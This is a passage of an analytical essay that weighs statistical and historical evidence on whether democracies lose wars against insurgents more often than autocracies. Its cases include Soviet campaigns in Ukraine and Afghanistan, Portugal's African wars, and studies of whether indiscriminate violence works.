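These results make it less likely that poor data alone kept democracy from reaching statistical significance. The same list of wars, despite its gaps and doubtful codings, showed the effects of occupation, mechanization and foreign help. An effect of democracy as strong as those would probably have shown up too, though a weaker one might not have.

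They also help explain the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, which the argument about voters cannot. The Soviet Union had the same three disadvantages there as the United States had in Vietnam, so on this evidence we would expect both to struggle whatever their form of government.

### Are democracies worse as occupiers?

A defender of Merom could reply that his argument applies only to democracies fighting abroad, because voters have more at stake in a war at home. All of Merom's cases are wars that a democracy fought outside its home territory, if one counts Algeria as outside France, as Mack does. An average over all wars could then hide the effect he describes. Suppose democracies lose 15 points more often than other states when they are occupiers and 15 points less often when they fight at home. With 19 wars as occupiers and 16 at home, the average difference would be only about one point,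 and a researcher would wrongly conclude that regime type doesn't matter.

Lyall tested this possibility by adding an interaction between democracy and occupation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × democracy + c × occupier + d × (democracy × occupier) + …

The new term equals 1 only when a state is both a democracy and an occupier. The effect of democracy is still b in a war at home, but b + d in an occupation. If voters make occupiers give up, d should be clearly positive, because a democratic occupier should lose more often than one would expect from adding the separate effects of democracy and occupation.

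The interaction was not significant. Occupiers lost more often than other states, but Lyall found no evidence that being a democracy made an occupier more likely to lose. This is his most relevant test for wars like Algeria and Vietnam, but it also has the fewest cases, because non-democratic occupiers are rare. Caverley's separate comparison of wars against insurgents abroad gives a similar result for defeats.

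## How much does the null result prove?

Lyall found no evidence that democracy makes a state more likely to lose to insurgents, even when the state is fighting abroad. This is weaker than showing that democracy makes no difference, because a study can miss an effect that exists.

How much the null result matters depends on the theory. Merom's theory requires democracies to lose more often than other states in the same position, so a reliable null result would come close to refuting it. Mack traced the pressure to withdraw mainly to being an external power, so a null result on democracy does little to weaken his theory. Lyall did find that occupiers lose more often.

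### Too few occupiers to compare

A null result rules out only the effects that lie outside its confidence interval. Researchers would report democracy's effect on the risk of defeat as "not significant" whether the interval ran from −3 to +3 percentage points or from −20 to +50. In the first case, democracy makes almost no difference. In the second, it could lower the risk by 20 points or raise it by 50, so the researcher has learned little.

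The most important comparison here, between democratic and other occupiers, has the fewest cases, with only 19 wars for democracies and 14 for the others after 1945. Suppose, hypothetically, that democratic occupiers lost 11 of their 19 wars (58 percent) and the others 6 of their 14 (43 percent). That 15-point difference would be a serious handicap, but its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −19 to +49 points.

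Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If non-democratic occupiers really lose 30 percent of their wars and democratic ones 50 percent, a simple comparison of 14 wars with 19 would reach significance only about one time in five. Researchers planning experiments commonly aim for 80 percent power, which this comparison would have only if democratic occupiers lost about 77 percent of their wars rather than 50.

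Showing that democracy makes no important difference would take far more wars. Suppose we ignore any effect smaller than 10 percentage points. Even if both kinds of occupier lost exactly 40 percent of their wars, we would need about 185 wars of each kind for the 95 percent confidence interval to rule out larger effects.

Lyall's test is stronger than these figures suggest, because his list begins in 1800 and includes older empires without elected governments, such as tsarist Russia. But the early wars are less relevant to Merom, who writes about modern democracies with mass newspapers and a large educated middle class. Also, states of every kind won about four-fifths of their wars against insurgents before the First World War, which leaves few defeats for regime type to explain.

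The result for all wars together is more informative. If the 84 matched democracies had about as many counterparts, a test would detect a rise in the chance of defeat from 30 to 50 percent about three times in four, but a rise from 30 to 40 percent only about one time in four. So the null result is fairly good evidence that democracies don't have a very large handicap overall, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, especially in wars abroad.

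### Factors that democracy may itself influence

Another objection is that some of the factors Lyall held fixed may be mediators, not confounders, meaning that democracy changes them and they then change the outcome. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. For example, a study that compared smokers only with nonsmokers whose lungs were equally healthy would make smoking look much safer than it is.

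Mechanization is a mediator if Caverley is right that voters push the army to replace soldiers with equipment. Suppose that mechanized armies lose 45 percent of their wars and other armies lose 25 percent, whatever the regime. Suppose also that 70 percent of democracies and 40 percent of other states have mechanized armies. With these invented numbers, democracies lose 39 percent of their wars and other states lose 33 percent. But anyone who compares only mechanized armies will find no difference between democracies and other states.

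If voters are the reason democracies mechanize, the six-point gap is an effect of democracy, and controlling for mechanization hides it. If rich countries tend both to be democratic and to buy more vehicles, the gap comes from wealth, and the control correctly removes it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so whether to control for mechanization depends on why armies mechanize.

Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, warns that what makes a country democratic may also affect how its insurgencies end. Getmansky gives mechanization as an example, since richer countries tend to be more democratic and have more mechanized armies. The Soviet army shows that an army can mechanize without pressure from voters. These points are the best case for Lyall's choice.

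Occupation is harder to classify. France conquered Algeria in 1830, under a king, so democracy can't explain why the French were there. But an elected government sent American troops to Vietnam, and Caverley argues that voters make such wars attractive. Democracy could also prevent rebellions at home, which would increase the share of a state's wars that it fights abroad.

The right choice of controls also depends on the question. Suppose a dictator is already occupying a neighboring country and wonders whether holding free elections would make him lose the war. He has his army and his occupation either way, so he should compare himself with democratic occupiers that have similar armies. A citizen who wonders whether democracy will make her country lose more small wars over the next century should also consider how democracy would change the wars her country chooses and the army it builds.

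Merom argues that the public forces a state to abandon a war it is already fighting, so his main claim resembles the dictator's question. The mediator objection therefore protects Caverley's theory more than Merom's. Even for Caverley, the hidden effect may be modest, because in his own comparison of wars abroad, democracies were more likely to draw but no more likely to lose.

### Insurgencies that never started

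Suppose doctors give vitamin C to patients already in hospital with flu and find that it doesn't reduce deaths. Getmansky points out that the vitamin might still stop people from catching flu or getting ill enough to need a hospital. Democracy might similarly prevent insurgencies or keep them small, and a study that looks only at large wars would miss this.

She argues that both sides think about who would win before they fight. If democracies were very good at defeating insurgents, potential rebels would usually leave them alone. If democracies were very bad at it, their governments would try to avoid war by offering concessions. In both cases, the democracies that ended up fighting would have fairly ordinary prospects and a record much like that of other states, so regime type could matter a great deal without predicting who wins.

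To test this, Getmansky used data on all countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007, including years without an insurgency. She counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, whereas Lyall required 1,000 in total. By her coding, governments won outright in 40 percent of the insurgencies that ended and insurgents won in 18 percent. Most of the others ended with minor or major concessions.

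Her main measure is the size of a government's winning coalition, the people whose support a leader must keep to stay in office. A dictator may need only a few generals and party officials, whom he can pay off individually. A president who needs millions of votes can't pay off each voter and has to offer public goods such as roads and security, which benefit everyone. These goods give people less reason to support a rebellion, and a government that provides them is also better equipped to stop one.

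Getmansky matched countries on factors such as income, urbanization and ethnic divisions, and found that governments with large winning coalitions were about half as likely to face a new insurgency (risk ratio 0.51, 95 percent interval 0.3 to 0.8). Their yearly risk was 1.7 percentage points lower, which implies a risk of about 1.8 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

The evidence is weaker when Getmansky measures democracy as a Polity score of 7 or more. Democracies then had fewer new insurgencies in the matched data, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Matching also excluded the United States, because no non-democracy was similar enough, and most years for the Soviet Union and China. She notes that removing such autocracies, which had few insurgencies, contributed to this result.

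Regime type did not significantly predict victory after matching, which is what her argument implies. But the estimate isn't close to zero. If, for illustration, a non-democracy had a 10 percent chance of winning in a given year, her Polity estimate would give a similar democracy about 4.5 percent. The interval runs from about 1.4 to 11.7 percent, so the data are compatible with democracies doing much worse or slightly better. A lower chance of winning each year could also mean that democracies take longer to win, without losing more often.

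She also tested whether legislatures, courts and other checks on a leader make a government less likely to win, a claim close to Merom's. She found no significant effect on victory or on the number of new insurgencies. Getmansky takes this as evidence that such checks don't weaken a government at war, since a government that knew they did would have tried harder to avoid fighting. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that governments know their own weaknesses, and the estimates for victory are again imprecise.

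Getmansky's results have little bearing on occupiers. She left out foreign interventions such as the American war in Vietnam because states enter them in a different way. Her data include a few colonial wars, such as Malaya, and the results for victory didn't change when she removed the cases in which the rebels could never have joined the government's coalition. One of her examples shows why empires need separate treatment. She compares Portugal, which had a new insurgency in 1964, with Romania, which remained peaceful in 1992 and had a larger winning coalition. But the Portuguese insurgency was in Mozambique, and Romania had no colonies that could rebel.

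Selection could also distort the record of occupiers, because they usually choose their wars. Suppose there are ten possible interventions, and an autocracy has a 70 percent chance of winning each of five and a 40 percent chance of winning each of the others. It fights all ten and wins 55 percent on average. Impatient voters reduce a democracy's chances by 15 percentage points in every war, so its leaders fight only the five easier ones and also win 55 percent on average. Comparing the two win rates would therefore miss the voters' effect.

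Matching can solve this problem only if the researcher can measure how difficult each war looked beforehand. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If Caverley is right that voters find cheap, firepower-heavy wars attractive even when they are unlikely to succeed, democracies will take on some hard wars that other states avoid, and their record will understate how well they fight.

### Studies that compare regimes differently

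Engelhardt compared democracies and autocracies well before Lyall did. In the 25 wars he studied, democracies won 6 of 16 and autocracies 3 of 9, with one partial success each. He concluded that regime type mattered much less than other factors, such as foreign support for the insurgents and whether their cause had broad appeal.

He also warned that differences in country size might hide a democratic disadvantage. Among the autocracies, the Soviet Union and China won three of their four wars, while the smaller Portugal, South Africa and Cuba managed only one partial success in five. All the democracies except Israel were large, and those large democracies won 5 of 14 wars, or 36 percent, compared with 75 percent for the two large autocracies.

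That comparison favors autocracies, but it includes only 18 wars. If large democracies and large autocracies had the same chance of winning, the autocracies would still do at least this much better about one time in five. The autocracies' three wins were in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Tibet, which the Soviet and Chinese governments regarded as their own territory. Their one loss was in Afghanistan, a foreign country. Engelhardt's figures therefore fit Mack's argument at least as well as Merom's.

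A later RAND study of insurgencies through 2010, cited in a War on the Rocks article, found that autocracies won 16 of 40 and lost 12. The article calls this record almost as good as that of democracies.

In *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency* (2016), Asal, Deloughery and Sin come closest to contradicting Lyall. They separate political competition from political inclusion, roughly whether the system is open to the whole population. South Africa under apartheid, for example, had competitive elections among whites but excluded most of its people. They found that neither had an effect by itself, but that states with both lost to insurgents much more often.

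Lyall's result doesn't rule this out. If half of all democracies were inclusive and only those lost more often, by 16 percentage points, the average effect across all democracies would be 8 points, which his matched comparison would probably miss.

Asal and colleagues explain their result much as Merom would, arguing that inclusive democracies are less willing to be as ruthless as necessary. But a government that depends on votes from the rebels' community may also be more willing to meet some of the rebels' demands. A study that counts such concessions as failure will record a political choice as a military weakness.

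Horowitz's conference paper *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars* found that democracies don't tire sooner in wars over their own territory. It covers 51 wars from 1944 to 2019 in which rebels claimed to represent an ethnic group in part of the country. In any given period, a war was 6.82 times as likely to end under an authoritarian regime as under a democracy. If a democracy's war had a 3 percent chance of ending each year, a similar authoritarian regime's war would have a chance of nearly 20 percent.

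Horowitz considered three explanations. Authoritarian regimes might win more quickly, democracies might settle sooner because their voters dislike the costs, or democratic leaders might find it harder to make concessions. The difficulty of making concessions fit the results best, and dislike of the costs fit worst. But the evidence for each is weaker than the overall result. When he separated negotiated endings from military victories by the state, authoritarian rule still had a large estimated effect on negotiated endings, roughly half its effect on all endings, but this effect was only weakly significant. Regime type had no significant effect on victories.

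He also thinks regime changes during wars may help explain why earlier studies of war length disagree. Burma's war with the Karens, an ethnic minority, began in 1949 and ended in 2012, but Burma was a democracy only until 1962. A study that records only the regime before the war will count all 63 years as a democracy's war. When Horowitz counted each war only up to the point where the regime changed, the differences between regimes grew.

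These results suggest that the effect of voters depends on what the war is about. Voters who would let a colony go may punish a leader who gives up part of what they consider their own country. We would expect this from Mack's argument about stakes, but not from a general theory that democracies are impatient. Similarly, in *Quick Victories* (2013), a study of disputes between states, Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller found that regime type did not predict victory once they controlled for the importance of the issue.

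Time could still work against democracies. In *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, Bennett and Stam (1998) studied wars between states from 1816 to 1990 and found that democracies' wartime advantages were short-lived, perhaps because voters lose patience.

*Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao 2026) models two other possibilities. Democratic armies may become less effective as a war goes on, or leaders who promised to win may delay surrendering because voters would punish them for breaking the promise too soon.

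Delay in admitting defeat could by itself make long wars look especially bad for democracies. Suppose a democracy fights ten wars, wins six within a year and has no real chance in the other four. If its leaders take five years to admit defeat in those four, it will have won every short war and lost every long one, even though its chances in each war never changed. In an earlier version of the article, Nakao concluded that both mechanisms might be at work. The models show how each could produce the pattern, but they don't measure how often either does, and they don't test wars against insurgents.

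### Why Merom has more to lose than Mack

Merom claims that non-democratic states are not prone to lose small wars. A few clear defeats are enough to put this claim in doubt, even when statistical power is low. Autocracies failed in five of the nine wars on Engelhardt's list, and one of these failures, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, is hard to blame on a lack of strength.

Merom could still be right that voters make an occupier somewhat more likely to lose. An effect of 10 or 15 percentage points would be hard to detect with so few cases, and the result for inclusive democracies is some evidence for one. But democracy would then be one disadvantage among several, which is much less than he claims.

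Mack's argument would be seriously weakened if autocracies did as well abroad as at home and only democratic occupiers struggled. Lyall found no sign of that pattern. Mack could accept a moderate disadvantage for democratic occupiers, since he allowed that open societies seemed more vulnerable.

The null result doesn't show that Mack was right about the cause. Occupiers may lose because they have less at stake, or because their soldiers don't speak the language and can't tell who the insurgents are. The support for Mack is also limited because fourteen wars are too few to show that autocratic occupiers face as much pressure to leave as democratic ones do.

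## Do governments without voters win by fighting longer and harder?

Non-democratic occupiers are too rare for good statistics, but some of their wars left enough evidence to show why the government stayed or left. Three useful cases are the Soviet campaign in western Ukraine after 1944, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Portugal's wars in Africa. None of these governments had to win a free election, but only the campaign in Ukraine ended in victory.

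### Who can remove an autocrat

An autocrat who mishandles a war may have to answer to his generals, his party colleagues or a rival minister. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that such people can punish many autocrats for their mistakes, much as voters punish elected leaders. Members of Argentina's military junta removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, once they had the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts.

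Plotters have to be able to count on each other. Suppose an officer gains 10 if a coup succeeds, loses 20 if it fails, and gets 0 if he stays out. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is better than two in three. If the ruler can also punish his family, raising the loss from failure to 90, the officer needs to be more than 90 percent sure. But the chance of success depends on how many others join, and they are all making the same calculation. A ruler with good informers can therefore keep them all out, even if they all want him gone.

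For this reason, Weeks looks at who controls the secret police and who appoints senior officials. Stalin controlled both, while Khrushchev had much less control over either. In her statistical test, democracies were no better than most autocracies at making credible threats in disputes with other states. The main exceptions among stable autocracies were those where one man could stop the elite from organizing against him.

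This doesn't show that autocratic elites make their leaders end long wars. In Weeks's theory, elites punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, so they might also keep him in a war he wants to leave.

### The Soviet Union in western Ukraine

The Soviet Union took western Ukraine from Poland in 1939, lost it to Germany in 1941, and returned with the Red Army in 1944. There it faced the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), the military wing of a nationalist movement. *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Zhukov 2007) cites a German intelligence estimate that the UPA had 80,000 to 100,000 members in May 1944. That autumn, the UPA could move almost freely through about a quarter of Ukraine, where more than 10 million people lived.

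The Soviet government sent tens of thousands of secret police troops, supported by the Red Army and local militias. They deported the families of insurgents, recruited informers and used agents disguised as insurgents. In October 1947 alone, they deported about 78,000 people. A 1953 Communist Party document listed 153,000 people killed, 134,000 arrested and 203,000 deported in western Ukraine since 1944. The number killed is well above the highest estimate of the UPA's strength in 1944. Some of the dead had joined after that, but many must have been civilians.

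According to Soviet records, the insurgents killed about 30,000 people, roughly 8,000 of them soldiers, police or militiamen. Soviet forces killed the UPA's commander, Roman Shukhevych, in 1950, and only small groups held out after that.

Stalin's government is probably the closest historical case to an occupier with no audience. No newspaper could criticize the campaign, and hardly anyone in the party or the army could have challenged him. The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, so a further 8,000 deaths over several years were unlikely to change its policy.

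But the Soviet Union had other advantages. It regarded western Ukraine as its own territory, which raised its stakes, and it could easily send troops there. The UPA received only intermittent help from abroad. It also lost most of its possible sanctuaries when the Red Army occupied eastern Europe and Polish and Czechoslovak border troops began cooperating with the Soviets.

The insurgents also alienated some of their supporters. They relied heavily on forced recruitment, often threatening the families of men who refused. *Choosing Violence in Irregular Wars*, an article based on declassified documents, argues that their violent campaign against collective farming gradually turned the villages against them.

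Zhukov concludes that having few restraints both helped and hurt the Soviet campaign. The government could watch and move the population in ways a democracy would have found difficult. But torture, rape and arbitrary arrests created sympathy for the UPA, which sometimes raided villages in Red Army uniforms to increase anger at the Soviets. Zhukov also found that the Soviet system had few ways of correcting its mistakes. The Soviet Union won anyway, but these mistakes may have made the war longer.

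### The Soviet Union in Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to save a communist government that was losing to a rebellion. The force grew to about 100,000 and fought the mujahideen, insurgents who had bases in Pakistan and weapons paid for mainly by the United States and Saudi Arabia. About 14,500 Soviet soldiers died, or roughly 0.005 percent of the Soviet population. The United States had lost more than five times that share of its own population in Vietnam, counting deaths from all causes.

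The Soviet government tried to hide the war in Afghanistan from its citizens. Newspapers showed soldiers planting trees and building schools, and officials discouraged families from mentioning Afghanistan on gravestones. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov criticized the invasion, the government banished him to the closed city of Gorky.

The army could also use methods that would have caused an outcry in a democracy. It bombed villages and destroyed crops and irrigation systems in areas that supported the insurgents. Estimates of the Afghan dead vary widely, but many are around one million. About five million people fled the country, mostly to Pakistan and Iran.

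Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and at first let the army step up its operations in Afghanistan. In November 1986, he told the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the war could last another 20 or 30 years unless they changed their approach. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reported that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every part of the country, yet the insurgents still held most of it. The Politburo agreed to aim for a withdrawal within two years. The last troops left in February 1989.

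If winning takes 20 to 30 years on average, the chance of winning in any one year is about 3 to 5 percent. In the earlier example of the staying rule, the occupier needed a yearly chance of more than 10 percent to justify staying. The Soviet leaders didn't calculate this way, but they reasoned similarly.

Soviet casualties can't easily explain the timing, since deaths fell from about 2,300 soldiers in 1984, the worst year, to about 1,300 in 1986. Gorbachev couldn't be voted out, but he did know that the war was unpopular. At a Politburo meeting in October 1985, he read out letters from soldiers and mothers who asked what the war was for. The letters may have influenced him, or he may have used them to support a case he already wanted to make.

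A change of leaders probably mattered more. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Dmitry Ustinov, three of the four men most responsible for the invasion, had died by the end of 1984. Gorbachev could call the war someone else's mistake. He also wanted better relations with the West and money for economic reform, and the war was an obstacle to both. This is close to what Mack expected from a closed system, where the argument about resources takes place inside the ruling elite. It also fits Kertzer's finding that resolve depends on who is in charge.

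The Afghan government, like South Vietnam's, outlasted the withdrawal of its ally's troops. It survived for three years with Soviet money, fuel and weapons, then fell in April 1992, a few months after the supplies stopped.

### Portugal in Africa

Portugal had been a dictatorship for decades when rebellions began in Angola in 1961, Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. By the early 1970s, it had about 150,000 troops in the three colonies, many of them Africans. More than 8,000 soldiers died over thirteen years, about half of them in combat. The deaths equaled about 0.09 percent of Portugal's population of nine million, a higher share than France had lost in Algeria.

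Portugal was a poor country, and defense took around 40 percent of the government's budget. A conscript could serve for up to four years, usually including two in Africa. The government censored the news and jailed its critics, but it couldn't keep young men from leaving. Large numbers of Portuguese emigrated in these years, mostly to find work, and many of the young men also wanted to avoid the draft.

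Portugal's army had largely contained the rebels in Angola, but the war was going worst in Guinea-Bissau. There, shoulder-fired missiles that the insurgents obtained in 1973 took away much of Portugal's advantage in the air.

Marcelo Caetano, who had replaced António Salazar in 1968, had little room to compromise. Hard-liners around the president regarded the colonies as part of Portugal and would have treated any concession as a betrayal. Their pressure kept Portugal in the war, which shows that a ruler without voters isn't necessarily free to end a war.

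Portugal's own army officers ended its wars in Africa. In July 1973, the government tried to relieve a shortage of officers by giving former conscripts a quick route to regular commissions. Career captains, many of whom had served several tours in Africa, saw men with less training moving ahead of them. They began meeting to defend their careers and soon began discussing the war itself. In February 1974, General António de Spínola, who had commanded in Guinea-Bissau, published a book arguing that Portugal could not win by force. The captains overthrew Prime Minister Marcelo Caetano on April 25, and all the African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

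Mack had predicted this withdrawal while the dictatorship was still in place. The coup supports his claim that a long war puts pressure on a closed system too, although his theory gives no way to predict when the pressure will become too great. Portugal's coup came after thirteen years of war, and a badly designed promotion rule was a major cause.

| | Western Ukraine | Afghanistan | Portuguese Africa |
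|---|---|---|---|
| Main years | 1944–50 | 1979–89 | 1961–74 |
| Occupier's troops | tens of thousands | about 100,000 | about 150,000 |
| Occupier's military deaths | about 8,000 | about 14,500 | more than 8,000 |
| Deaths as a share of population | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| Foreign help for the insurgents | little | a great deal | substantial |
| Result | victory | withdrawal | withdrawal after a coup |

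The Soviet Union lost about the same share of its population in western Ukraine, where it won, as in Afghanistan, where it gave up. The stakes and the amount of foreign help for the insurgents differed much more. Gorbachev also had to persuade a Politburo, while Stalin hardly had to persuade anyone. These wars are too few to show which of these differences was decisive.

These governments also didn't fight unusually long wars. The United States stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years, about twice as long as the Soviet Union, though with far fewer deaths. Lyall, too, found no clear difference in how long governments with and without voters kept fighting once he controlled for other factors.

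### The case for brutality

If autocracies have an advantage, it may be in how harshly they can fight. In *Death Solves All Problems*, Byman (2016) uses RAND's count of wars to argue that autocracies have a better record than American doctrine suggests.

He describes a distinct set of authoritarian methods. These governments can deport whole communities, as the Soviet Union did with roughly 10 percent of the population of the Baltic states during and after the Second World War. The deportations cut off the guerrillas' food and supplies. Authoritarian governments also already have large secret police forces, which can get information through blackmail and bribes when nobody offers it willingly. And they can win the support of an important group without making wider reforms. In the 1990s, for example, the Egyptian government made concessions to the religious establishment in return for support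 against jihadists.

Byman also thinks these governments can tolerate losses far better than democracies. During Russia's first war in Chechnya, in the mid-1990s, independent television showed the violence and the army's failures, and opposition to the war grew. In the second war, which began in 1999, the state controlled the news much more tightly and discontent was lower. But the second war also followed an invasion of neighboring Dagestan by Chechen-based fighters and deadly bombings of Russian apartment buildings, so many Russians probably thought more was at stake, regardless of what television showed.

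Most of Byman's evidence concerns governments fighting at home, so little of it applies to occupiers. He notes in *‘Death Solves All Problems’* (2015), the journal article behind his essay, that he doesn't focus on authoritarian states that intervene in other countries. Lyall found that states of every kind did worse in such interventions.

Authoritarian governments also have weaknesses in this kind of war. Byman points out that they often can't trust their conscripts, that corrupt officers let weapons reach the insurgents, and that commanders chosen for loyalty tend to be poor at their jobs. Some of their methods are also common among democracies. Britain, for example, forcibly moved civilians in Malaya, and Zhukov (2013) reports in *Population Resettlement in War* that combatants did so in almost a third of counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816.

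### Does indiscriminate violence backfire?

Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that violence usually deters people only if it is selective. If soldiers punish a farmer for feeding the insurgents and leave his neighbor alone, other farmers have a reason to refuse the insurgents food. But if they burn the whole village, refusing protects no one, and joining the insurgents, who at least offer weapons and a place to hide, may be safer than staying neutral. Kalyvas collected about 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which violence against whole communities led to more resistance.

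Many of these cases don't show what would have happened without the violence. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village that German tanks destroyed during the Second World War. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74 because the partisans split their existing bands in half, as moving in large groups had become too dangerous. The increase could be mistaken for backlash.

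Lyall looked for a better comparison in Chechnya. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian artillery at two bases, Shali and Khankala, shelled 73 of the 147 towns and villages within range. He studied 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people. The base at Shali fired at random times so that insurgents could never be sure it was safe to move. At Khankala, according to court cases and witnesses, drunken soldiers did much of the shelling. If nobody chose targets because of what the villagers had done, the villages that weren't shelled can show what would have happened in the others without shelling.

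He didn't rely on chance alone. He matched each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, using population, poverty, altitude and the presence of a Russian garrison, among other factors. He also matched them on the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. For example, the small village of Sharo-Argun, where a strike killed one person in June 2005, went with Guni, another poor mountain village that had seen no recent attacks. He then compared how the number of insurgent attacks changed in the 90 days after each strike:

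| Average attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the others, a difference equal to 24 percent of the shelled villages' earlier level. Subtracting the change in the other villages removes the effect of anything that reduced attacks everywhere, such as bad weather or the decline of the insurgency.

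The insurgents might have moved their attacks to nearby villages, so Lyall also compared 420 villages near shelled ones with 420 near villages that were not shelled. Attacks fell by about 7 percent near the shelled villages and 6 percent near the others, which makes such a move unlikely. But he counted only villages within five kilometers, so the comparison would miss men who left to join a group in the mountains.

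A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that this kind of shelling isn't truly random. The concern is fair because gunners may have had information that Lyall couldn't see. Matching on recent attacks reduces the problem but can't remove it.

Even if the estimate is right, it answers only a small part of the question. Lyall warns against using results from a 90-day window to explain who wins wars. He also couldn't say whether better treatment of civilians would have reduced attacks even more. These strikes were a small part of the violence in Chechnya, so both groups of villages already had good reason to fear the Russian army.

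By contrast, in a 2011 study of Vietnam, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas reported that American and South Vietnamese bombing in 1969 tended to move the hamlets it hit towards communist control. They measured who controlled a hamlet, whereas Lyall counted attacks. Both results can be right, because insurgents who control a village may have few government soldiers there to attack.

### Why the studies disagree

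In *Repression Works*, Zhukov (2022) suggests that violence increases resistance until the violence passes a certain level, after which it suppresses resistance. He assumes that civilians mainly want to survive, so they support whichever side makes it more dangerous to support the other.

An army with poor information has to use much more violence to have the same effect. Suppose every shot hits someone, and the army wants to hit 30 insurgent supporters. If three out of four shots hit the right people, it needs 40 shots and hits 10 others. If only one in four does, it needs 120 shots and hits 90 others. Most governments stop well before that point because they lack the means or the will. They therefore do enough harm to create enemies but not enough to frighten people into submission.

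Zhukov tested this using data on more than 35,000 acts of government violence and 9,000 acts of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. In one of his models, a district with no government operations in a month had less than one rebel attack the next. After 100 operations it had 18 attacks, and after 250 it again had less than one. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the other countries he studied, 71 in all, though the share ranged from 60 to 96 percent depending on the data and the model.

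The rise in resistance is better supported than its collapse. Chechen districts averaged 17 government operations a month, so very few observations come from the extreme levels at which resistance is supposed to collapse. Zhukov's second model predicts 297 rebel attacks just before the collapse, but no district in the data had more than 64 in a month. Estimates at these extremes depend heavily on the shape of the model. Attacks may also drop after a month of extreme violence because the army was finishing off a group that was already beaten.

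His results on information fit Byman's argument better. In the first model, governments with many secret police agencies reached the turning point at about half the level of violence that others needed. If this relationship is causal, an autocracy's main advantage may be knowing more about its people, which lets it use less force. But that advantage is hard to take abroad. The KGB had spent decades building informer networks at home, but it started with far fewer contacts in Afghanistan.

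Governments' use of brutal methods also depends on the kind of war they are fighting. In a 2004 study of 147 wars since 1945, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that governments were much more likely to turn to mass killing in guerrilla wars than in others. They defined mass killing as intentionally killing at least 50,000 civilians within five years. Among guerrilla wars, it was most likely when the insurgents had strong support from civilians or seriously threatened the government. They argue that governments do this to destroy the population that feeds and hides the guerrillas.

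Mass killing can therefore look less effective than it is. Suppose governments fight 50 weak insurgencies without mass killing and beat 40 of them. They also fight 20 strong insurgencies, using mass killing against 10 of them. They beat 4 of those 10, and 2 of the other 10. In this invented example, mass killing doubles the chance of beating a strong insurgency. But governments win only 40 percent of the wars in which they use it, compared with 70 percent (42 of 60) of the wars in which they don't, because most of the wars without mass killing are against weak insurgencies.

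It is also possible to overestimate how much mass deportations help governments win. If only governments with overwhelming control can carry them out, those governments may have been likely to win anyway. This could be true of the Soviet victory in Ukraine.

The two Soviet wars suggest that borders matter as well. In both, the government tried to separate the insurgents from their supporters. It deported families from western Ukraine to remote parts of the Soviet Union, where the police could watch them and the UPA could not reach them. Most of the Afghans who fled the bombing went to Pakistan and Iran. In Pakistan, they lived in camps where the mujahideen parties distributed aid and found recruits. Driving people from their villages therefore cut the UPA off from its supporters but helped supply the mujahideen.

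### Rulers with nowhere to withdraw to

Byman wrote in early 2016 that by conventional standards Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, should have been losing his war. Assad wasn't an occupier, since he was fighting in his own country, but his case shows how much brutality can achieve for a ruler whose survival is at stake. His forces besieged and bombed cities, tortured prisoners on a large scale and used chemical weapons. By most estimates the war killed around half a million people, and it drove more than half the population from their homes. With help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, Assad had regained most of the large cities by 2020.

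Assad then lost power in less than two weeks. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the northwest. They took Aleppo within three days, and on December 8 they entered Damascus and Assad fled to Moscow. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah that autumn, and Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine.

Assad had every reason to keep fighting, but many of his soldiers had less. They were mostly poorly paid conscripts serving under corrupt officers, and whole units left their posts. These are among the weaknesses Byman had listed. A week into the offensive, Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but it came much too late. By then the rebels were advancing openly from city to city, so the final campaign is better evidence about the state of Assad's army than about guerrilla war.

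In Mali, officers took power in 2020, arguing that the elected government was failing against jihadist insurgents. They pushed out the French troops helping to fight the insurgents and brought in Russian mercenaries. UN investigators found that Malian soldiers and their foreign partners killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. The government dissolved the country's political parties in May 2025 and soon afterwards gave its leader a renewable five-year term without an election.

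The government had still not defeated the insurgents by then, despite the harsher methods and the absence of elections. In September 2025, JNIM, the local branch of al-Qaeda, began attacking the fuel trucks that supply the capital, Bamako. The fuel shortage became so severe that in late October the government closed schools nationwide for two weeks.

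## If not the voters, what makes occupiers lose?

Governments without voters have also lost to insurgents, so voters can't be the whole explanation. Lack of resolve may not be either, because a strong state that is fully determined to win might still lose if it fights in the wrong way, wants something that force can't deliver, or can't find its enemies among the civilians.

### Fighting in opposite ways

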